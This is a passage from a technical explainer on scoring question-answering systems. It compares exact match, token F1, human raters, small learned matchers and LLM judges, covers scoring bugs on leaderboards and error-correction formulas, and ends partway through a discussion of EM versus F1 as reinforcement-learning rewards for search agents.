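Exact match gives 0 to a list of guesses, a negated answer and a correct full sentence. This strictness does little harm if a correct answer can take only a few forms and the gold list contains them all. Strictness is an advantage if an almost correct answer is no better than any other wrong one.

### Answers with only a few possible forms

Exact match is safest when the possible answers form a closed set, such as "yes" and "no" or the option letters of a multiple-choice question, because these answers have no aliases that the gold list could omit.

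In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared exact match on option letters with a model judge. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions in six languages with a letter and a brief explanation, and people checked about 310 of the answers. Exact match and the human raters agreed 98.1% of the time on whether the chosen option was right. This figure slightly overstates the agreement, because the researchers settled the rules for finding the letter after the ratings were in. The judge accepted 55 answers whose option was wrong.

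The judge marked 66.0% of the answers correct, while the reviewers marked only 37.9%. About half of that gap arose because the reviewers also rejected right letters with wrong explanations. By letter alone, about 52% of the answers were correct. But the judge's errors would have changed one of the study's conclusions, because the difference in accuracy between English and Hindi questions was 19.8 points with exact match and only 3.8 with the judge. The same judge agreed with people on 89.8% of short free-text answers to trivia questions, so its weakness on option letters doesn't extend to every kind of answer.

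The scoring code still has to find the answer letter in each response. Yeom and colleagues found no letter in 1.5% of 345,600 responses and counted those as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about teaching children to read, searches for the letter with six patterns and sends a response to a model if none of them match. It leaves answers that are still unclear out of the average. Because this favors models that often fail to name a letter, the benchmark also reports how many answers it left out.

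The standard normalisation recipe is unsuitable here because it deletes the article "a". This turns the gold answer "A" into an empty string, so a system that outputs nothing would get an EM of 1.

Exact match also suits identifiers and single numbers, because people write them in few ways. For example, the vehicle registration code of an Indian district might be "LD-04", and deleting the hyphen makes "LD04" match too. A prompt can narrow the forms further. *GAIA* (2023), a test of AI assistants, asks for a short string, a number or a comma-separated list and states the required format in the prompt. Its scoring code then normalises each answer by type.

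Exact match is the better choice when the answer's form is part of the task. If a question asks for 6/8 in lowest terms, a score that compared only values would wrongly accept "6/8" because it equals 3/4.

### When a near miss is simply wrong

Token F1 gave two thirds of a point to a date with the wrong year, and it also gives partial credit to wrong names. "George H. W. Bush" has an F1 of 0.86 against "George W. Bush", although they are father and son. Exact match gives 0 in both cases. For names, however, exact match is the better choice only if the gold list includes the correct aliases, because it rejects any that are missing.

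In medicine, the need for an exact answer depends on the quantity. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,047 calculations from patient notes, and 440 of them required an exact match. These were dates, such as a baby's due date, and scores that add up points for risk factors. The scores had to match exactly because they are whole numbers, and being one point off means the model misapplied a rule. For laboratory values, physical measurements and dose conversions, an answer within 5% of the gold answer counted as correct. Rounding can produce a small, harmless difference in a dose, so exact match is not always the better choice for doses.

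Exact match can also miss a dangerous error if the code uses the standard normalisation, which deletes punctuation. A gold answer of "2.5 mg" becomes "25 mg", so a generated answer of "25 mg" gets an EM of 1 despite being a tenfold overdose. Scoring numeric answers requires a normaliser that keeps decimal points and minus signs.

A score can also give partial credit for words but require numbers to match. *DROP* (2019), a dataset of questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage, sets F1 to 0 if the numbers in the generated and gold answers differ.

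### Cost, repeatability and error bars

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends code-based scoring wherever possible because it is fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. A model judge can cost more than the work it scores. In a file-conversion test described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same item. In another test from *Beyond Leaderboards*, one did so on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. These judges mostly chose the better of two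 answers, which is often harder than comparing an answer with a gold answer, so the rates may be lower in question answering. The flips also mostly averaged out, and the main judge produced nearly the same ranking every time.

A researcher who keeps the scoring code and the gold list can rerun exact match years later and get the same result, but may lose access to an LLM judge. A provider withdrew an older model that Ayyagari had planned to use. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, one judge became unavailable after scoring the Portuguese essays and before scoring the English ones.

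The average EM is also a proportion, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, so its uncertainty follows from the average p and the number of questions n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for independent questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

EM is a proportion, so its standard error can be calculated from the published score and the number of questions. A system with an EM of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. Calculating the standard error of mean F1 requires the score of every question. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the proportion formula for F1 too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

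When two systems answer the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question. With EM, the difference in score depends only on the questions that exactly one system got right. Suppose the first system scores 62% and the second 59% on 1,000 questions, and the first alone is right on 70 and the second alone on 40. The standard error of the 3-point difference is then 1.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference would look like noise.

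Scores need wider error bars when several questions share a passage, because a system that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

None of these error bars account for the credit that systems lose when the gold answer list is incomplete, and a larger sample of questions doesn't restore that credit.

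### Writing questions with one answer

Question writers can prevent much of this loss by choosing questions that have only one answer. OpenAI did this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". If an answer could change over time, they had to specify the time in the question, for example by naming the season of a television series.

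Another person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two agreed. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader rejected 56 of these answers. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were correct, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 involved a problem with the question or its gold answer. They therefore estimate that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. One faulty question asked about an exhibition that had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce in two years.

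Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made further corrections in *SimpleQA Verified*, which cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed most of the others because they were near-duplicates, overrepresented a topic or relied on websites that restrict use by AI companies. They also dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 whose sources disagreed on a number by more than 5%. They corrected gold dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

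They then decided how exact each numerical answer had to be:

| Kind of number | Rule | Share of numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and quantities that are exact by nature | exact match | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | within about 1% | 42% |
| Very large quantities | within about 5% | 6% |
| Codes and errors in the data | excluded | 8% |

For example, the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (The papers call this score F1, but it combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted, and doesn't measure word overlap.) The ranges can be too wide. For a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, an answer that is off by 100,000 counts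 as correct.

Even with carefully written questions, both versions use a language model as the grader. A single correct answer can still be worded in several ways. "Sasha and Malia Obama" names the same two people as "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama", and many models answer in full sentences. Careful questions do little to prevent these differences, which caused about half of the mismatches that Kamalloo and colleagues found. The SimpleQA grader also separates wrong answers from refusals, while exact match gives both the same score.

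### Correct numbers marked wrong on DROP

Numbers can be written in fewer ways than names, but scoring code can still score them incorrectly. Hugging Face added DROP to its public ranking of AI models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. In *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face traced the low scores to two faults.

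One was in the normalisation. Suppose that the gold answer is "10" and the model writes "10", then a blank line, then "Passage:" and further text. The code handled this as follows:

1. It split the text at spaces but not at line breaks, so "10", the blank line and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It deleted the colon.
3. It rewrote every piece that it could read as a number in decimal form. The gold answer became "10.0", but the model's piece also contained a word, so it stayed as it was.
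4. It cleaned up the remaining white space, which finally separated "10" from "passage".

The code then compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match. A correct number followed directly by a line break could never match.

The other fault was the stopping rule, which ended the model's output at the first full stop. The rule cut an answer of 12.25 to "12", and none of the five models that the investigators examined closely got a single decimal answer right. It also let other outputs run too long. The prompt contained sample questions with answers, and better models imitated this pattern by starting another passage after their answer and stopping only at its first full stop. The extra words lowered their F1.

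Cutting the existing outputs at the first line break made the DROP scores consistent with the models' other results, but it could not restore decimals that the stopping rule had cut off. Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples, which would take a lot of computing time. The leaderboard's code also followed the official DROP code closely, so someone would first have to write a new version of the scoring. The company removed DROP from the leaderboard until there was a new version.

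### Testing for mathematical equality

The leaderboard later had similar trouble with MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. To get credit, a model had to end with a fixed sentence containing its answer. The code extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the gold answer. In 2025 the company replaced this code with a program called Math-Verify, and Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists the errors that the old code had made at each step:

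- **Extraction:** The old code found nothing if a model introduced its answer in other words or put it in a box, as mathematicians often do.
- **Conversion:** It couldn't read some intervals, matrices and percentages.
- **Comparison:** It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and "k = 1" as different from "1".

Math-Verify accepts more answer formats, converts more kinds of expression and tests whether the two values are equal. Hugging Face used it to rescore all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model was credited with 61 more solved problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from finding the answer rather than from a better test of equality. The top 20 on this test changed completely. In the overall ranking, the first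 four places stayed the same, but many models further down moved by 200 places or more.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested Math-Verify and two similar programs against GPT-4o's verdicts, 1,000 of which they had checked against human judgement. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct, but the programs rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers, and 22% on a harder dataset. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Its reward code therefore first checks whether the converted answer is the same string as the gold answer, and runs the equality test only if it isn't.

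### Reading the rejected answers

The most direct way to find out whether exact match suits a dataset is to read a sample of the answers it rejected and count how many are correct. If none of 50 randomly chosen rejections is correct, the share among all rejections is probably below 6%. If several are correct, the reasons they were rejected show what to fix, such as a missing alias, a faulty normaliser or an unclear prompt. A separate sample for each system is best, because their miss rates may differ. The same counts can also be used to estimate a system's true accuracy. The check should also include a few accepted answers, because exact match can accept errors like the tenfold overdose.

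An unlisted answer that many systems give is worth reading first. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found gaps in its gold lists because many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, shows how much checking rejected answers by hand can change a score. Anthropic mentions that its grading rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes the cause and the repair. The benchmark's creators had run each task three times and accepted answers within the range that these runs suggested. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and a tiny difference in the decimals counted as an error. Other tasks could be interpreted in more than one way. After checking the rejected answers by hand, the creators accepted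 the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed one task that nobody could complete any more. The agent's score rose from 78% to 95%. These faults had been much harder to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks, so checking rejections from older systems can't replace checking those from the system being tested.

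## When is judgement by people or models needed?

Anyone who checks rejected answers by hand must be able to tell which ones are correct. This often requires knowing the subject, or at least reading the question. Exact match and token F1 only compare the generated answer with the gold answers, so they use neither the question nor any knowledge of the subject.

### What no comparison of words can settle

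Some correct answers share no words with the gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions". EM and token F1 are both 0 for this pair, and no threshold or normaliser would change that. Such pairs are more common when answers are long, because people can reword an explanation in far more ways than a name.

In other cases, the generated answer and the gold answer don't contain enough information to tell whether the generated answer is correct. "1524" and "the 16th century" are compatible, but whether the vaguer answer is good enough depends on the question. "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" has two correct answers, ten weeks apart, depending on the day someone asks.

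Judging other answers requires outside facts. A clue on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* asked which capital the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote an encyclopedia-style entry about. The expected answer was Moscow, and a contestant said Saint Petersburg. Russia's capital moved from Saint Petersburg to Moscow in 1918, during Kropotkin's lifetime, and the show's panel later accepted the contestant's answer.

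The gold answer can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions from four reading comprehension datasets and discarded 39 because their gold answers were incorrect. A scoring method that relies on the gold answer will reject correct answers to such questions, even if it handles paraphrases well.

### Asking people

The procedure Kamalloo and colleagues used for their 12 systems is a good example to follow. Their two raters could search the web but did not know which system had written an answer or whether the answer was on the gold list. A third person settled disagreements.

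Hiding the gold answer lets raters notice when it is wrong, but they then have to find the correct answer themselves, which is seldom realistic for specialist questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from questions in two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and had people grade models' free answers. Even though the graders saw the reference answer, they used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute per answer on average.

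Quick ratings are much cheaper. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, paid raters $15 an hour and expected 300 verdicts an hour, or 12 seconds and 5 cents per verdict. A rater can compare two short answers in 12 seconds but can't research one.

Raters also need practice. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) trained their raters on model examples, then required them to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks before the main scoring began. Three people then scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

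Even careful raters disagree. The two raters in Kamalloo and colleagues' study differed on 13.6% of the answers. If each errs independently on a share e of the answers, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e), so 13.6% disagreement means each is wrong on about 7%. A majority vote of three such raters would then be wrong on about 1.5%.

This is probably too optimistic, because the raters' errors weren't independent. They disagreed mostly on questions like "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" and "who dies in the lost city of z", which are ambiguous or ask for a list. A third rater breaks the tie but doesn't make the question clearer. It is better to drop these questions, or at least to report results with and without them.

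### Small learned matchers

Between string scores and large model judges are small classifiers trained on human verdicts, such as BEM. PEDANTS is smaller still. Li and colleagues based it on the rules of quiz competitions, whose organisers have had decades of practice in judging answers consistently. They adapted seven rules for written answers:

1. Widely known aliases are acceptable.
2. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
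3. A less detailed answer is acceptable if it includes the essential information.
4. Extra detail is acceptable if it contradicts neither the question nor the gold answer.
5. Sharing many words with the gold answer is not enough.
6. Irrelevant or inaccurate additions make an answer wrong.
7. A correct answer is acceptable even if it isn't on the list.

PEDANTS first predicts which rule applies and what type of question it is ("who", "when" and so on). It passes these predictions to a second classifier, along with token F1, precision, recall and the weighted word counts of the question and both answers. Both stages use logistic regression. The training data were the rated SQuAD pairs that Bulian and colleagues collected for BEM, plus examples written by GPT-4.

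The rules are needed because answers with the same F1 can deserve different verdicts. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". "Joseph Biden" is acceptable under rule 1, but "2021" fails rule 2 if the question asks when Biden became president.

The raters in Kamalloo and colleagues' study accepted "1960" for "July 4, 1960", so they would probably have accepted the year here too. Human accuracy figures from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

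Li and colleagues measured what each method needs to score 10,000 answers:

| Method | Time | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM or token F1 | 3 seconds | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | none |
| RoBERTa matching (similar to BEM) | 5 minutes | 499 MB | none |
| Prometheus 2 (an open model trained to grade) | 19 hours | 12 GB | none |
| GPT-4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | – | $120 |

At 5 cents each, 10,000 human verdicts would cost $500.

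GPT-4 agreed best with people overall. PEDANTS came next in ranking systems, putting all the models in the right order on four of six datasets, though most of these had answers from only three models. EM and token F1 did well on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but much worse on datasets with longer answers. Prometheus 2 was the slowest method and still did badly on short answers. For example, it rejected "four" as the answer to how many albums a band had recorded when the gold answer was "four albums".

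The other methods have typical errors too. The vocabulary of PEDANTS is limited to the words in its training data, so it can't match "chilly" with "cold". RoBERTa matching tends to match words that occur in similar contexts, such as "left" and "right". GPT-4 treated "Western Europe" as equivalent to "Central Germany".

None of these methods gives partial credit for an answer that is true but less specific. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, test whether one answer follows from the other. "July 4, 1960" implies "1960" but not the reverse, so a scorer can give the more specific answer a bonus and the more general one partial marks. This partial credit is based on the information in the answer, whereas token F1 bases it on shared words. They report that their method agrees with human judgement more closely than earlier methods do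 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is a general language model with a prompt that describes the grading task. The code fills in the prompt for each answer and reads the verdict from the model's output. Ho and colleagues' prompt has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare the predicted answer with the gold answer, given the question |
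| Criteria | "Correct" if it matches or is a valid alternative, such as another correct way of writing a name; otherwise "incorrect" |
| Output format | One of the two labels between fixed markers, so that code can find it |
| Examples | Six graded answers, such as "American" for a nationality listed as "United States" (correct) |
| Question, gold answer, model answer | The case to decide |
| Context | The passage, for use in unclear cases |

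A model judge doesn't always need the source passage. Kamalloo and colleagues gave the judge only the question, a gold answer and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Ho and colleagues found that leaving out the passage raised their best judge's correlation with human verdicts from 0.85 to 0.91. They suggest that comparing two short answers is too simple a task to need the extra text. They also found that prompt wording made little difference overall, though it mattered more for small judges than for large ones. The correlation for Mistral 7B ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 depending on the prompt.

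The judge doesn't need to score every answer. Ho and colleagues ran it only on answers that had failed EM and counted exact matches as correct. Running it on all answers instead usually changed a system's score by less than a point.

Some judges give grades instead of a yes or no. The judge in *Judge's Verdict* awards 0, 2 or 4 points. It grades each answer twice, swapping the order of the gold answer and the model answer, and averages the results, because the order can affect a model's verdict.

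The gold answer is the most important field. Without it, the judge has to know the correct answer itself. Chandak and colleagues compared judges with and without a reference answer on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They measured agreement by Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. (The comparison was with Math-Verify, which itself rejects some correct answers.)

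Results were similar on the free-text questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as another human did. Without it, they did clearly worse, and over 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

This result applies only to questions with one correct answer, which may be worded in different ways. Chandak and colleagues had dropped all other questions, more than half of the total. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, comparing the answer with one reference graph is of little use, but checking it for a cycle is easy.

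### How closely judges agree with people

Ho and colleagues made the most direct comparison of model judges with EM and token F1. They had eight models answer the 161 questions with valid gold answers, and one of two annotators labelled each of the 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect. In the first version of the paper, the correlation with these labels was 0.17 for EM, 0.36 for token F1 with a cutoff of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The latest version, which has a new title, revises the figures for EM and token F1 to 0.22 and 0.40. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.3 raises its correlation to 0.45, which is still far below the judge's.

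The figures for EM look worse than they are. Suppose that EM accepts a share E of the answers, all of them correct, and that people accept a share A. The correlation between the two verdicts is then

correlation = √(E × (1 − A) / ((1 − E) × A))

With E = 0.3 and A = 0.9, the correlation is 0.22, even though every answer EM accepts is correct. It is low because EM rejects two thirds of the correct answers and few answers are wrong. The same miss rate gives a higher correlation on harder questions, such as 0.46 with E = 0.15 and A = 0.45.

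Correlation can also make a judge look too good. Han and colleagues point out that a judge who scores every answer 0.3 points too low can still have a correlation of 0.95 with people. They therefore add Cohen's kappa, which counts actual agreement and subtracts what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their human raters had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. Of the 54 models tested as judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Of these, 27 also agreed with individual raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other, or slightly more closely. A stricter definition of "about" gives 18 models, and a looser one gives 33. Size was not decisive, and Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation, ahead of several newer and larger models.

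Most of this evidence is in English. Akkiraju and colleagues also tested four model judges on the 400 Telugu answers for which EM and token F1 had rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.49 with human ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a correlation of 0.86. Google's open Gemma 3 models reached 0.80 with 27 billion parameters, 0.81 with 12 billion and 0.57 with 4 billion. The researchers had refined the prompt to raise this correlation, so these figures may be slightly too high.

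Two judges with similar correlations can score the same answer quite differently. One gold answer gives the date of World Meteorological Day, 23 March, with the number spelled out in words. Gemini gave "March 23" in Telugu the full 5 points, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma gave it 1. When Akkiraju and colleagues replaced Gemini with this Gemma model as judge of 2,001 answers, 46% of the scores fell and 21% rose.

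### Where judges go wrong

Long answers were the main problem in 2023. Kamalloo and colleagues found unsupported claims in 47 of the 86 zero-shot InstructGPT answers that human raters had rejected. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT wrote a detailed answer about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

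These errors changed the ranking. When InstructGPT was the judge, the zero-shot set-up scored 9 points higher than the few-shot one, but with human judges it scored 4 points lower. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation.

GPT-4's lower count and the later results of Chandak and colleagues both suggest that better judges make this error less often. But those tests used questions with short, unique answers, so anyone scoring long answers should still check by hand how the judge treats false details. Extracting the final answer first makes the comparison easier, but false statements elsewhere in the response then no longer count against the system.

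A better judge doesn't fix wrong gold answers. The correlation of 0.85 in Ho and colleagues' study excludes the 39 questions with wrong gold answers, nearly a fifth of the sample, so the judge would probably agree less with people on the unfiltered datasets. In the 2023 study, the judges accepted most paraphrases that EM had missed, but did hardly better than EM on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong gold answers.

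A model judge's agreement with people also varies with the kind of answer. For Ho and colleagues' best judge, the correlation was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names but only 0.35 for occupations. In one example, a model was asked which profession two people shared and named five, including the correct one, "actor". The judge accepted the answer and the human annotator didn't. Although the sample had only 72 answers about occupations, a dataset with many such questions needs its own check of the judge against people.

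How well a model judge agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one model rate 1,600 summaries that two groups of people had already rated for qualities such as coherence and fluency. The model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they weren't answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did.

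The quality of a summary is more subjective than the correctness of a short answer, so the gap should be smaller in question answering. But even there, a judge's measured agreement with people would depend on whether the raters insist on exact dates or accept the year. Anyone reporting that a judge agrees with people should therefore state who the raters were and what instructions they had.

A model used as a judge may also favour its own answers. Ho and colleagues looked for answers that a model accepted when judging itself but that six other judges all rejected. These made up 5.8% of the answers that had failed EM for Llama 3.1 8B, and less than 1% for three other models. The count can't separate self-preference from general leniency, because a lenient judge would also accept other models' wrong answers. Either way, the effect is small when the judge sees a gold answer, and Chandak and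 colleagues found no sign of self-preference.

### A cheap mixed design

People don't have to read every answer to produce a good estimate of accuracy. Suppose that a system answers 1,000 questions and 400 of its answers match exactly. Someone draws 150 of the other 600 at random, and raters accept 60 of them, or 40%. The estimated accuracy is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64

Only the second term depends on the sample, so the standard error is

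0.60 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 150) = 0.024

The accuracy is therefore about 64%, with a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 69%. If raters had instead read 150 answers drawn from all 1,000, the standard error would have been 3.9 points. To reduce it to 2.4 points, they would have needed to read 400 answers, including about 160 exact matches that were already scored as correct.

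This estimate assumes that every exact match is correct, which raters can test on a few dozen of the 400 matches. The standard error of 2.4 points covers only the uncertainty from sampling the misses. If the 1,000 questions represent a larger set, the standard error rises to 2.6 points.

Comparing two systems requires a separate sample of misses from each. If each system's estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. To detect smaller differences, the raters have to read more of the misses, or a model judge can read them all.

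### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A judge's acceptance rate is a biased estimate of accuracy, but anyone who knows how often the judge errs can correct it. Two rates are needed. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's observed acceptance rate combines correct answers it accepts with wrong answers it accepts:

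observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimates both rates from answers labelled by people, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for errors in those estimates.

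In the mixed design, the 150 answers that people have read can provide the rates. Suppose that the judge accepts 54 of the 60 answers that people accepted and rejects 81 of the 90 that they rejected. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 0.90. If the judge accepts 264 of all 600 misses, or 44%, the corrected rate is

(0.44 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.425

The estimated accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.425, or 65.5%, compared with 66.4% without the correction. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 points for the human sample, calculated on the same basis. The judge's 600 verdicts improve the estimate only a little because the 150 human labels still limit the precision of the two rates.

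The correction fails when its denominator is too small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases and that the confidence interval can grow sharply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the judge must at least do better than guessing.

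The corrected rate can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. Its judge had a specificity of 91/94, so it would label about 3% of pairs similar even if none were. When the observed rate was below that, the study set the corrected rate to zero. To get confidence intervals, it repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and redrawn error rates.

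A simpler correction starts from the human labels and adds the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all the misses and its rate on the labelled ones. In the example, people accepted 40% of the 150 answers, while the judge accepted 42% of these and 44% of all 600. The estimate is

0.40 + (0.44 − 0.42) = 0.42

This gives an accuracy of 65.2%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the difference by a weight that minimizes the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares PPI++ with the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ needs human labels for each system, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of labels for many systems, but only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

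Scores from 2023 show that a model judge's error rates can differ between systems. A judge that does better than guessing and has the same error rates on every system ranks the systems correctly, because its acceptance rate rises with true accuracy. But InstructGPT accepted 77.1% of the zero-shot answers and 67.8% of the few-shot ones, while people accepted 71.4% and 75.8%. Its error rates must have differed between the two systems, so a correction with shared rates would have left them in the wrong order. A study that compares a terse system with a wordy one should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each.

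## Is exact match or F1 the better training reward?

A wrong score misleads the people who read it, and when developers also train a system on the score, the errors change the system.

The choice between EM and F1 as a reward matters most for search agents, which are language models that look things up in Wikipedia or on the web before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward is often the EM or token F1 of the final answer. Search-R1, a widely copied training recipe from 2025, uses EM. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 because its training questions have short gold answers, and it gives −1 to any output in the wrong format. *SearchGym* (2026) also uses F1 as the reward, but uses a model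 to judge answers in the final tests.

The gold answer lists used to compute these rewards are short. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the 169,615 questions that they and Search-R1 train on. Only 7,750 (4.57%) have more than one gold answer. All of these come from Natural Questions, where they make up about a tenth of the questions, and none come from HotpotQA, which supplies 90,447 questions. Some questions don't need a second gold answer, since about 3% have "yes" or "no" as the answer and about 10% a plain number. The others, which are most of the set, include many whose answers are names or dates that people write in several ways.

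A model that answers "Tim Cook" when the gold list has only "Timothy Donald Cook" gets an EM reward of 0, the same as for naming the wrong person. If another attempt at the question used the full name, training makes "Tim Cook" less likely. The model can learn some patterns in the gold answers this way, such as keeping answers short, but it can't tell from the question which form of a name the annotator copied.

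Training data has other faults besides missing wordings. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes a clean-up that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find faulty questions and gold answers, and removed 62% of a training set drawn from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The share depends on how strict the model was, but a reward based on such data will often be wrong.

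### How a score becomes a training signal

Many developers train search agents with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the standard version, the advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including its search queries.

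Take the question about the 50th star on the US flag, with "July 4, 1960" as the only gold answer, and suppose the model makes these five attempts:

| Attempt | Correct? | EM reward | F1 reward | F1 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 4, 1961 | no | 0 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 1960 | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| August 21, 1959 | no | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1959 | no | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1912 | no | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

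With exact match, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, even though one attempt was correct. With F1, the mean reward is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.29. The correct year gets a positive advantage, but the wrong date gets a larger one because it shares more words with the gold answer.

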